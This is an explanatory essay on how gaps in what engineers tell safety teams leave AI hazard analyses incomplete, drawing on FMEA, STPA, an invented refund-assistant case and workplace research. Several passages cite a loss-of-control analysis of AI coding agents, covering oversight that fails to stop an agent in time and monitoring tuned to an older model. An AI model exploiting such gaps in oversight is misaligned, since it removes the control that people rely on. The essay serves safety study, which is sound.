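# How Information Sharing Between Engineers and Safety Teams Affects the Completeness of AI Hazard Analysis

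## How hazard analysis works and how a missing detail becomes a missing hazard

Hazard analysis is a structured way to list the dangerous states a system can get into, and their causes, ideally before anyone is harmed. Safety engineers developed it for aircraft, nuclear plants, chemical plants and other systems in which a single accident can kill. In recent years, AI developers and researchers have begun to apply it to chatbots, recommendation systems, self-driving cars and the coding agents that AI companies run on their own software.

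With all of these techniques, an analyst can examine only the system as they know it. At an AI developer, much of the relevant knowledge belongs to the people who train the model, connect it to other software and change it from week to week. If nobody tells the analyst that the system can do something, nobody works out what happens when the system does it wrongly. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens at AI companies, or whether it accounts for more missing hazards than other causes do. Most of what people know about it comes from older industries.

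According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the safety analysis of a system depends on "correct and complete knowledge" of it. The report sets out a safety assessment in eight steps, starting with hazard analysis. The other seven build on that analysis: scoring the risks, planning safeguards, writing safety requirements, building to them, testing, monitoring the system in use, and certifying it. A hazard missing from the analysis therefore gets no score, safeguard or test. Monitoring may still reveal it, but only after people have started using the system.

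### Losses, hazards and completeness

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system, or the people it affects, find unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a practical guide for safety engineers, lists the loss of sensitive information and of customer satisfaction alongside death and injury. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. In the handbook's example, a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material. Whether anybody falls ill depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest town is, and engineers may be unable to control either. The release is treated as the hazard because engineers can control it.

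*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies these definitions to a company that lets an AI agent write its code. One of the eight hazards it lists is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. This mismatch can lead to the loss of proprietary information or of human control over the company's codebase.

Hazards are properties of whole systems. The textbook chapter *Safety*, from Carnegie Mellon University, makes the strong claim that a trained model cannot be unsafe by itself, because harm begins only when software acts on the world or people act on its output. A model's test scores are therefore of limited use to an analyst who does not know whether its output goes to, for example, a screen, a payment system or a brake.

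Completeness is the share of a system's real hazards that the analysis lists. If a system has forty hazards and the list contains thirty of them, completeness is 75%. In practice, nobody knows the total, because it includes hazards that everyone has missed. People can estimate completeness, for instance by comparing the lists of separate teams, but they can never measure it directly, and no technique guarantees a full list.

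People who have to defend an analysis therefore argue from how they did it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a set of model arguments for showing that a system is safe, bases the claim of completeness on appropriate methods and suitably qualified and experienced people, then addresses the inputs and outputs of the analysis in turn. A process audit covers similar ground, since it checks how people did a safety analysis, what information they used and who took part, rather than testing the product. What engineers tell the analysts is one of the inputs, so even well-qualified people who apply a sound method correctly may be working from a description that leaves something out.

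### Engineers and safety teams

"Engineers" here means the people who design, train, build and change the system, including machine-learning researchers. The "safety team" is whoever analyses the hazards, which may include safety engineers, responsible-AI reviewers, and preparedness or safeguards staff. A "system detail" is a fact that the analysis needs, such as a function, an interface, a permission, a data source, a known failure or a recent change.

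Companies differ in how they divide safety analysis between engineers and safety teams. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who work on or teach about complex engineered systems. Some described dedicated safety teams, while others said their organisation expected every employee to do safety analysis.

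Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. Eleven were researchers in responsible machine learning, nine were analysts or advisers such as ethics reviewers, eight were managers, and only two were engineers who design and build the systems. These numbers do not measure how the industry staffs such work, because the interviewers recruited through their own contacts and looked for a balance of roles. They do show that some people review machine-learning systems for a living without building any, and those reviewers have to get the system details from somebody else.

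### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is a long-established technique from reliability engineering. The analyst fills in a table row by row, following seven steps that Rismani and colleagues set out for machine learning. Each step requires information that engineers are likely to have first.

| Step | The analyst's task | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
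| Functions | List everything the system has to do | Every function, including rare, internal and new ones |
| Failure modes | Write down how each function can go wrong | Failures that have turned up in tests, logs and complaints |
| Effects | Trace what each failure leads to and score its severity | Who or what acts on the output |
| Causes | Explain why the failure would happen and score how often | Data sources, tools, interfaces, recent changes |
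| Controls | Find what would catch the failure and score how hard it is to detect | Reviews, monitors and limits on permissions, with their blind spots |
| Risk priority number | Multiply the three scores | Corrections to any score that rests on a wrong assumption |
| Actions | Decide what to change, worst first | What the team is able to change |

Every later column depends on the first. In health care, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a team from several disciplines draws a flowchart of the whole process before identifying any failures. This gives people who know different parts of the process a chance to notice a missing step.

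The causes column requires the most input from engineers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI and lists causes such as mislabelled training data, changes in the collection of documents that a model searches before it answers, altered interfaces to outside tools, and weak control over changes. An analyst outside the engineering team would discover few of these by using the product. A change in the document collection can alter the system's answers without any change to the model.

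The scores usually run from 1 to 10, so the risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000. In the usual convention, which *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) follows, the detection score stands for difficulty, and a failure that nobody would notice gets a 10. (Rismani and colleagues word the scale the other way round. Multiplied in, that would push an obvious failure above a hidden one.)

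Multiplying the three scores has a known weakness. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, compares a failure with severity 10, occurrence 8 and detection 3 with another that has severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 10. Both come to 240, although the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance. In 2019, the American and German car industries published a handbook that replaced the number with an "action priority" giving severity the most weight, but both methods rank only the failures already listed in the analysis.

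### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

FMEA focuses on parts and functions that fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the observation that accidents also happen when every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental firm in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though no component had failed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem: people and machines must keep the system within safe limits, and a loss follows when they do not.

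The analysis has four steps. In the first, the analyst defines the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, and by deciding what is part of the system. To do this, the analyst needs to know what the system is for, whom it affects, and which parts of its surroundings the designers control.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the things they control, the commands that go down and the feedback that comes up. An AI system can appear in it twice, as a controller when it makes decisions and as a controlled process when people train and monitor it (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Carlucci and colleagues' diagram for an AI coding agent has three controllers (a safety and security oversight function, the company's software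 engineers and the agent itself), with the codebase at the bottom. For this step, the analyst needs engineers to provide every command each controller can give, the permissions behind it, and the feedback the controller gets about what happened.

Carlucci and colleagues had no such help and reconstructed a typical developer from public documents. In a companion analysis of the published rules, they found four control actions with no owner assigned in the documents: keeping access policies up to date, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter, pausing or restricting the AI, and reporting incidents. They note that owners may well exist inside the companies. An outsider can't tell whether nobody is responsible for an action or the documents just don't mention who is.

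The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The analyst checks each command for these four problems. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller might give no brake command on landing, brake during a normal take-off, brake too late after touchdown, or stop braking too soon. The check on duration applies only to commands that last for some time, so the analyst marks it "not applicable" for one-off commands. At this step, engineers have to explain the circumstances in which the system gives each command and any quantity attached to it, such as how hard to brake.

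Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". The proof covers the ways a command on the diagram can be unsafe, but it does not show that the diagram includes every command.

In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would not be carried out correctly. A frequent cause is a wrong process model, meaning the controller's internal picture of the thing it controls. Carlucci and colleagues work through a case in which the oversight function orders an AI agent to stop, but too late, because the warning sat in a queue or the decision had to pass through a slow procedure. To write this scenario, an analyst must know how long warnings take to arrive and who has to approve what, which a diagram of the software will not show.

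STPA can work with some missing information. An analyst can begin with one controller, one command and one controlled process, and gaps in the diagram often prompt useful questions. Leveson and Thomas advise against deliberately leaving out anything the team already knows, because that only makes the work harder.

### An invented example: the assistant that gives refunds

The following case and its scores are invented. An online shop is about to release a customer-service assistant that runs on a language model. The engineers describe it to the safety team as a tool that looks up orders and answers questions about them. It can also pay refunds to a customer's card without human review, but nobody mentions this.

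From the description the safety team draws a control structure with five control actions. The assistant looks up an order, sends an answer, or passes the conversation to a person; a support worker can take over a conversation; and a manager can change the assistant's instructions. The real system has six, because the assistant also issues refunds. With four prompts for each action the team goes through 5 × 4 = 20 prompts, where a fully informed team would go through 6 × 4 = 24. That is 83%. The four missing prompts would have produced something like this:

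| Prompt | Unsafe control action for refunds |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The assistant pays no refund when the shop owes one |
| The command is wrong | The assistant refunds a person with a made-up story, pays more than the price, or pays the wrong card |
| The command is mistimed | The assistant pays before the goods have come back |
| The command lasts too long or too short a time | Not applicable, since a refund is a one-off payment |

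A score of 83% can be misleading because it counts every prompt equally, even though some lead to far worse harm than others. The commands on the diagram all concern words and records, but the missing command moves money, and a fraudster who finds a story that works can use it many times. If the engineers had instead forgotten to mention that the assistant can change the colour of the chat window, the score would have been the same, but the omission would have done no harm.

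The team has one chance to catch the omission without help. STPA begins with losses, so someone may have written "the shop loses money" on the first day, and may later notice that no command on the diagram could cause that loss through a wrong payment. A good analyst would then ask the engineers whether the assistant can affect payments. But little in the description of an order-lookup tool would lead anyone to expect a wrong payment.

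The gap is larger in FMEA because a whole function has no row. Suppose the highest-scoring row in the team's table is "shows one customer another customer's order", with severity 7, occurrence 3 and detection 4, which multiply to 84. A row for "refunds the wrong person" might have had severity 8, occurrence 4 and, because nobody reviews the payments, detection 9. Its score of 288 would have made it the most urgent item, but the table looks finished without it.

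Suppose the engineers do mention the refunds but not that nobody reviews them. The analyst assumes that somebody checks the payments, gives detection a 3 and arrives at 96, a third of the correct figure. The mistake is serious, but any engineer who reads the row can correct it. If the hazard had been left out, there would be no row to prompt a correction.

### Why one hidden component removes more than its share

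Many hazards arise between components, as with the rental cars and the ferry, so an analysis that omits a component also omits every pair that includes it. A system of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With ten components there are 45 pairs, and each component belongs to nine of them. Analysts who don't know about one of the ten components therefore miss 10% of the components but 20% of the pairs.

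Hiding one of *n* components removes 2/*n* of the pairs and 3/*n* of the groups of three. When *n* is ten, 36 of the 120 groups of three are missing, or 30%. Hiding two of the ten components removes 17 of the 45 pairs, or 38%.

The arithmetic gives the number of combinations that analysts cannot consider, not the number of hazards they miss, because many components never affect one another. A hidden component may affect nothing important, or everything in the system may pass through it. In the invented example, the refund function takes the price from the order records and the reason from the conversation, which the customer controls.

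The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows how two details can combine to cause an accident. When the lander's legs unfolded, their sensors gave false signals of a touchdown. This behaviour was expected, but Leveson and Thomas suggest it was left out of the software requirements because the landing software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Someone who knew only about the false signals, or only about the early start, would not have seen a reason for alarm.

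### Four kinds of gap

A detail can be missing from an analysis because nobody told the analysts about it. Leveson and Thomas describe a test in which a Navy pilot followed orders to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile. The software had a feature that substituted another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody knew about the feature, although someone must have designed it.

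Withholding means knowing a relevant system detail and choosing not to pass it to the safety team. The reason need not be a bad one. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of a safety meeting before a flight trial. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too many tasks at once, is not sure whether this counts as a safety matter, and says nothing.

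Information can also arrive too late. In the same imagined meeting, the operators ask whether a piece of equipment can cope with a certain flight profile, and nobody can tell them. The project managers had known that the operating specifications were missing, but had not expected this to need attention after the design phase. A hazard revealed by a late detail may still get onto the list, but there are fewer ways left to address it. Leveson observes that when safety analysis comes after most of the design work, changes are so expensive that people feel strong pressure not to find serious problems. A safety team that hears about the refunds the evening before launch can do little except ask for a delay or accept the risk.

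A detail can also be correct when the analysts receive it and later go out of date. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. Years earlier, tests had shown that the reactor's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor. According to Leveson, the catalyst's composition then changed over time and nobody repeated the tests, so everyone still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

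This kind of gap has many chances to arise in AI products. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees said that the work is never done, because as soon as you finish reviewing a system you have to start again. Carlucci and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a company replaces its model overnight while its monitoring remains tuned to the old one. They inferred this from public documents and did not observe it at any company. The problem is familiar enough in other industries that SAE International (2021), a standards body for vehicle engineering, placed new emphasis on managing changes when it revised its FMEA standard.

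Finally, engineers may describe a detail too generally. "The assistant resolves problems with orders" is true and covers refunds, but hardly anyone would write a row about refunds after reading it. As Leong and colleagues put it, the more general the information, the greater the uncertainty. For the same reason, Leveson and Thomas warn against labeling arrows in a control structure with terms such as "Commands" or "Status".

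A coarse diagram can be appropriate, though. The handbook recommends starting with a simple diagram and adding detail later, and a diagram that included everything would be unreadable. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple and present their results as exploratory. The problem arises when a team stops at the simple diagram and treats the resulting list of hazards as complete.

### Three explanations of incomplete analyses

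One explanation is that engineers hold details back. A systems engineer told Martelaro and colleagues that other engineers might not share everything with a safety team because they did not consider the systems engineers "technical enough". Another is that no one has all the relevant knowledge, because it is scattered across roles and teams whose ways of assessing risk Rismani and colleagues call "disjointed and inconsistent". The third is that the methods are weak. In Leveson's view, they overlook hazards between working parts even when experts apply them. This weakness has led to adaptations of STPA for AI, such as the one in *From Silos to Systems* (2024).

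## The view that engineers hold details back

The first argument for this view is that engineers have an incentive to keep quiet. An engineer who tells the safety team about a troublesome feature may have to answer questions, redo work or delay a launch, while one who says nothing will often face none of this. In the invented refund example, one sentence from an engineer might have led the safety team to require a person to approve every payment, which a team close to launch may not want.

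If engineers respond to these incentives even occasionally, a better method of analysis will do little to help, because the withheld details never reach the analysts. But it is hard to show that engineers do respond to them. The most direct evidence from AI development is one remark in a small set of interviews.

### One systems engineer's complaint

Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people and interviewed eight of them for 30 minutes each. The central finding for this view, that engineers might not share everything with a safety team, comes from only one interviewee, the systems engineer whose colleagues doubted that systems engineers were "technical enough".

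That participant was describing other people's motives. No engineer in the study admitted to holding anything back, and Martelaro and colleagues give no example of a missing detail or a hazard overlooked as a result. Their participant list includes a start-up founder, a safety lead at an autonomous-vehicle company and several consultants, but nobody with the title of systems engineer, so readers can't tell what kind of company the remark describes.

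None of the interviewers' published questions is about whether engineers hold details back. The subject may have come up in response to a question about people's biggest frustrations with hazard analysis. The other participants did not raise it, but that is only weak evidence that it never happens where they work.

Some related findings make the remark more believable. Martelaro and colleagues report that organisations have been discouraged from looking for hazards to avoid culpability. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance to make sure they had approval to talk. The interviewers had expected more of their contacts to agree to an interview, and suspected that the subject was sensitive because knowing about a risk can make a company liable for it. These findings suggest that people in the industry are careful about what they say on hazards. But being careful with visiting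 academics is different from being careful with a colleague on the safety team, and if a company avoids hazard analysis altogether, its engineers have no analysts to withhold details from.

Another participant's team usually left its designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". As far as anyone knows, the designer was willing to talk, and the team didn't ask. In both cases, though, engineers decided who was technical enough to take part, and that decision can exclude the analyst who needs an answer as well as the colleague who has it.

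### Seven companies that build safety-critical products

More evidence comes from older industries. Wang, Graziotin and colleagues (2018), in *Communication channels in safety analysis*, studied how people exchange information during safety analysis at seven companies that make car parts, medical equipment and factory systems, mostly in Germany and China. They surveyed 39 people, interviewed 21 others and read internal documents. One researcher also spent three weeks at one company, sitting in on meetings and watching the daily work of its functional safety department, which is responsible for keeping electronic systems safe when a part malfunctions.

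Four of the study's seven companies are a parent company and three of its subsidiaries, and 51 of the 60 participants worked for that group, so the sample is less varied than the number of companies suggests. Only nine participants were developers, compared with 23 managers, so the study mostly records how information flow looks to people who don't write the code.

Wang and colleagues list ten main challenges. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their descriptions, not one of their findings.

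| Challenge | What participants described | Did someone choose not to share? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Staff need permission to read or send the most sensitive files | Yes, as a matter of policy |
| Fragmented information | Files on the server lack critical details or are out of date | No |
| Inconsistent information | The requirements tools are current, but separate documents lag behind | No |
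| Delayed replies | During an urgent complaint, nobody could reach a colleague online or by phone | No |
| Poor tools | New project software does not connect properly to the existing tools | No |
| Misunderstandings between developers and safety experts | Safety experts who know engine controls struggle with a new type of control unit | No |
| Language, distance and culture | A parent company keeps design details from its subsidiaries | Possibly |
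| Unwillingness to communicate | Technical departments see no need to share safety knowledge with purchasing or sales | Yes, but not with safety analysts |
| Storage, access and rules | Staff are unsure which rules apply when they send files | Partly |
| Missing technical documents | Analysts lack the design documents for functions taken over from an older product | Possibly |

The people who showed "unwillingness to communicate" worked in technical departments, including functional safety, and did not want to share knowledge with purchasing and sales. One expert saw no need to. Because safety specialists were among those keeping knowledge to themselves, this is not direct evidence that engineers hold details back from safety teams. It does support the systems engineer's account of the motive, since here too people who considered themselves the experts doubted that another department could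 contribute much.

Confidentiality is more relevant to hazard analysis. Safety analysis results describe a product in detail, so the companies sorted them into levels of secrecy. One interviewee said that colleagues avoided emailing safety requirements, although they did not clearly know the rules and went by experience. Someone in that position will probably err on the side of sending less.

Wang and colleagues were mainly worried about leaks. They recommend rules for spoken communication and suggest replacing some of it with text. That advice could make hazard analyses less complete. In their survey, 28 of the 39 respondents used personal discussion for safety analysis, more than the researchers had expected, and people preferred to write down their results rather than the discussion that led to them. If a company restricts conversation, some details will have no other way to reach the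 analysts.

The closest thing to a documented case of a safety analysis that lacked details because someone else kept them involves the parent company and its subsidiaries. The subsidiaries built new products on older ones and inherited some of their functions, but the parent company, or the department that had made the original product, kept the detailed architecture documents. One interviewee pointed out that analysts have to consider how the new functions connect to the old ones, so they can't examine the new functions alone.

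It is not clear why this happened. Wang and colleagues suggest distrust between cultures, different national regulations, problems with access rights, and records that were incomplete to begin with. Incomplete records would not be a case of withholding. If the parent company did withhold the documents, someone far above the engineers may have made that decision, and the engineers could have been willing to help.

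### Why autonomous-vehicle companies guard their crash data

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations that work on self-driving cars. In the interviews, held in 2023, they asked why companies rarely share crash and near-crash data with other companies, academics, regulators and the public. Sandhaus and colleagues write that sharing is political even within a company, but the cases they describe involve sharing with outsiders.

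All of the participants already thought sharing was useful. One thought it absurd that so many autonomous cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Most of the participants' companies already blurred people's faces, so they did not treat privacy as a serious obstacle. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that privacy is sometimes an excuse for not sharing.

The main obstacle was that the data reveal how a company builds its cars. Participants said a competitor could learn how the company defines safety, how its machine-learning systems work, where its vehicles fail, and who might be liable. For example, one participant's team reasoned that a cyclist hit by a car will probably end up lying on the ground, so they treated anyone lying there as a sign of a serious collision. Anyone who received their labelled data could copy the idea. Another participant said that much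 of the data came from internal prototypes that had never gone into production.

A hazard analyst wants much the same information, because the failure-modes column of an FMEA should list where the vehicle fails. The interviews also show that people can fully understand the safety benefits of sharing and still decide against it.

Fear of helping a competitor is a good reason to keep data from another company, but a weak reason for engineers to keep it from their own company's safety team. This fear should matter more when the analysts are outside assessors, contractors, or employees of a partner company that also builds AI.

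### Why an engineer might keep quiet

The systems engineer in Martelaro and colleagues' study described engineers holding details back because they have low regard for the analysts. Engineers need not be arrogant to feel this way. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that the traditional safety experts did not know enough about a new control unit to understand its development in detail. An engineer who expects an analyst not to follow a long explanation has an understandable reason not to give it. But analysts who are told less also learn less, which gives the engineer more reason to think little of their knowledge next time.

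Fear of delay is a plausible reason for engineers to hold details back, but it has the least evidence. Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees talked a lot about time pressure. One had developed a new method of hazard analysis, which a company liked but found too complicated for its schedule. This explains why a company skips an analysis, but not why engineers would leave details out of one that goes ahead. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which discusses how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, cites research in which groups behaved more dishonestly when they stood to gain together. It suggests that releasing a model or raising the company's market value could be a shared reward of this kind. Neither Martelaro and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe an engineer who hid a detail to protect a launch date.

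Fear of blame is easier to explain, at least on the company's side. If a review reveals that a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond properly, a court may later treat this as evidence of negligence. A hazard that someone recorded but nobody acted on can therefore create more legal risk for the company than one nobody recorded. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists this among the reasons employees may censor themselves, but it offers an argument and does not measure how often they do. Individual engineers may also have a simpler motive, such as not wanting colleagues to know that a failure was their fault.

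Engineers who hold details back because of secrecy, rather than fear, may just be following instructions. According to the same source, employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may worry about breaking them when they talk to external reviewers. Within a company, staff who don't know exactly what the rules allow, like those in Wang and colleagues' study, may follow a stricter rule than their employer intended.

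Finally, an engineer may believe that a detail is irrelevant. This counts as withholding only if the engineer thought of mentioning the detail, such as the refund function, and decided that the safety team didn't need to know. The safety team's list of hazards is the same if the engineer never thought of mentioning it, so it is very hard to tell from the outside how often engineers withhold details.

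### Research on knowledge hiding and silence

Connelly, Zweig and colleagues (2012) studied similar behaviour in workplaces generally. In three studies using different methods, they found three forms of what they call knowledge hiding: evasive hiding, playing dumb and rationalised hiding. Suppose an analyst asks an engineer what the shop's AI assistant can do with payments. An evasive engineer talks about looking up orders instead and promises to send the rest later. One who plays dumb claims not to know. One who rationalises says that the payment system is confidential, which may be true.

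Distrust of colleagues predicted all three. This fits only loosely with the idea that engineers tell less to analysts they look down on, because an engineer can trust an analyst's intentions and still doubt their technical ability. *Secrets in the shadows* (Wiggins and Wang, 2025) also links hiding to a lack of trust, and describes evasion and playing dumb as especially damaging to trust. If both claims hold, hiding and distrust reinforce each other. According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for using AI to spread know-how within organisations, other research has linked hiding to competition, a feeling of owning the knowledge, and hostility or abuse.

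None of these studies deals with hazard analysis, and the usual definition of knowledge hiding excludes the cases that matter most to it. *Understanding knowledge hiding in organizations* defines hiding as withholding knowledge that someone else has requested. A safety team that has never heard of the refund function has little reason to ask about it, so an engineer can withhold it without hiding knowledge under this definition.

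Organisational psychologists use the term "employee silence" for keeping a concern or a piece of information to oneself when nobody has asked. They use "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without suffering for it. An engineer who thinks highly of the safety team may still say nothing because they worry about how a manager will react.

### What AI company staff expect when they raise concerns

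There are signs of this worry at AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and ran an anonymous survey. *AI Companies*, AIWI's appeal to these companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that a large share of insiders did not know or understand their employer's internal reporting system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or make their working life harder. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing.

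AIWI does not say how many people it heard from, and it is campaigning for a change that their answers support. The answers show that some staff are afraid, but not how many. They are also about reporting wrongdoing or serious risks, and most system details involve neither. Telling the safety team that an assistant can pay refunds, for example, is part of an engineer's ordinary work. The fear becomes relevant when a detail is awkward, for instance because it shows that someone skipped a test.

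*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated companies' written commitments and did not measure how staff behave. It gave OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture because the framework refers to a policy on raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. OpenAI (2026) has since published a revised version of that policy, which it says protects employees' right to raise AI safety issues. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the company's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. An engineer afraid of creating legal trouble might well hesitate to use these channels.

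Some people do speak up, and most of the whistleblowers in a collection of named cases that AIWI last updated in March 2026 had first raised their concerns inside the company. One of them, Shane Jones of Microsoft, warned internally about violent and harmful pictures from an AI image generator, then took his concerns to regulators and the public in 2024. The company changed the product, and Jones still works there. But a list of whistleblowers leaves out everyone who decided to say nothing. To learn about those people, AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for staff at six leading AI companies, with questions about what stops them from speaking up.

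### The objection that non-sharing is seldom a decision

Critics of this view can accept all of the above and reply that most missing details are left out unintentionally. Queen's School of Business' *Research Brief* on Connelly and colleagues' work distinguishes hiding knowledge, which is always intentional, from failing to share it, which usually happens just because people don't have the knowledge. According to *Hivemind*, most tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have trouble putting into words, also stays unshared for reasons that are "not volitional". Employees don't know who could use it, and nothing prompts them to pass it on. *Hivemind* proposes a tool to solve this problem, which is a reason for some caution, but the explanation is sensible.

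Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, develops the objection for software companies. In one example, a developer knows that part of a system keeps data for 72 hours after deletion, but sees this as a technical trade-off rather than a question about users' privacy, and so has no reason to mention it. Gogoll argues that important knowledge can be left out of a decision even when the developer is willing to raise concerns and the manager is willing to listen. Better incentives to disclose would not be enough, because the developer does not recognise that there is something to disclose.

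Gogoll makes a conceptual argument about ethical problems in software and does not count how often this happens. The argument also applies to hazard analysis, since data that stay in a system after deletion can still leak. It fits some of Wang and colleagues' findings, because five of their ten challenges involve no choice to hold anything back and only two clearly do. The objection is probably right as a claim about frequency.

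Defenders of the view reply, first, that choosing not to mention something and overlooking it become hard to tell apart over time. Gogoll also describes how organisations discount what developers say outside their official expertise, so that colleagues reframe, postpone or dismiss their concerns. Gogoll does not draw this conclusion, but a developer may well stop raising concerns after this has happened three or four times. A newcomer to the team would see only an engineer who never mentions such things, and might assume the engineer was unaware of them.

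The other reply is that withholding can do a lot of damage even if it is rare, because people don't choose at random what to hide. In a hypothetical case, a team of engineers knows 100 relevant details about its system, and ten of them are serious failures that would embarrass the team. If the engineers forget to mention 20 details at random, the analysts miss two of the ten serious failures on average. If the engineers forget nothing but hide five of the serious failures, the analysts receive 95% of the details but miss half of the serious failures. One of Wang and colleagues' experts said that 90% of the information is sometimes fully sufficient for safety analysis, but whether it is depends on why the other 10% is missing.

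The example is a little unfair to the objection, because oversights aren't random either. Engineers are most likely to overlook the importance of details that look routine, like the 72 hours in Gogoll's example, and some of those details are dangerous. But oversight and concealment should lead to different answers when an analyst asks a direct question. If the analyst asks how long the system keeps deleted data, a developer who had never thought about it will say 72 hours, while one with something to hide will change the subject, claim not to know or mention a confidentiality rule. Researchers could compare what engineers volunteer with what they say when asked, and check both against the code and the logs. Neither Martelaro and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues did this, so their interviews can't show how many of the missing details were secrets and how many an analyst could have learned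 by asking.

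## The view that no one has the whole picture

According to the structural explanation of incomplete analyses, an analyst's direct questions often don't help because no one person knows the answer. Engineers are willing to explain their own part of the system, but information about the rest is spread across other teams, suppliers and software tools, and nobody has the job of putting it together.

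Suppose three teams work on the shop's refund assistant. The payments team knows the assistant can send money to a card. The team that writes its instructions knows the assistant takes the customer's word for what went wrong. The fraud team knows its checks cover only refunds that staff enter by hand. Each team would willingly tell the safety team what it knows. But only someone who has heard from all three can see the hazard, which is that the assistant could pay anyone who tells a plausible story, without a fraud check.

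### Launch targets, optional reviews and datasets without an owner

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people between June and August 2022. Only two were engineers, so the answers mostly show how the problem looks to people who need system details from engineers.

The companies rewarded researchers for publishing and product teams for launching. One research scientist expected that a product team, if asked to do a risk assessment, would call it a nice idea but say the company didn't measure their performance that way. These rewards resemble the incentive to keep quiet, but engineers can respond to them without hiding anything. They may answer every question a reviewer asks and spend the rest of the week on the launch, which leaves nobody with time to describe how the parts fit together.

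Participants from four of the six companies said their companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes. Rismani and colleagues found that adoption is patchy where such review is opt-in. In those cases, reviewers learn about the products whose teams volunteer, but may hear nothing about another product that uses the same model.

Responsibility for datasets was unclear too. A product manager wondered who should check that the data used in adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) are representative. It could be the research team or the managers of the products that rely on the tests. If each wrongly assumes that the other has done it, both will tell a safety team in good faith that the data have been checked.

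One research scientist found it "very difficult" to "get people to write down a model of the entire system". Without such a model, an analyst can't draw STPA's control structure. Rismani and colleagues treat the difficulty as a gap in knowledge, because machine-learning systems are so complex that people struggle to say what belongs to the system. The scientist did not say why it was difficult, so people may also have been reluctant to write the model down.

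### Where data scientists and software engineers lose information

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. Of these practitioners, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering. The study examined how data scientists and software engineers work together and did not cover hazard analysis, but the information that did not pass between the two groups is often information that a safety team would need from one of them.

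Much of the missing information was about what the product is for. In 13 of the organisations, a team built the model first and the product around it later. Model teams often received some data, a goal such as predicting something accurately, and little explanation. They rarely received requirements other than accuracy and data security. A data scientist in this position can't tell an analyst how the model's output will be used or by whom, and the analyst needs to know who will act on it to fill in the effects column of an FMEA.

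Knowledge about data was even harder to find. Written descriptions were almost never sufficient, and people kept the missing details in their heads. One participant worked with data rows that had up to 10,000 features because colleagues "just dump features there". Some data sources changed without notice. In organisations where the product team supplied the data, the model team had no direct contact with the people who had collected it, so misunderstandings could last a long time. One participant wanted to spend a week or two with a single person who understood the data.

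The teams found other problems only when they combined their work. At one organisation, the product and model teams had made different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this late in the project, after much back and forth. Shared words also caused confusion because "performance", for example, tends to mean accuracy to a data scientist and response time to a software engineer. An analyst who hears that performance drops at busy times could therefore record the wrong failure.

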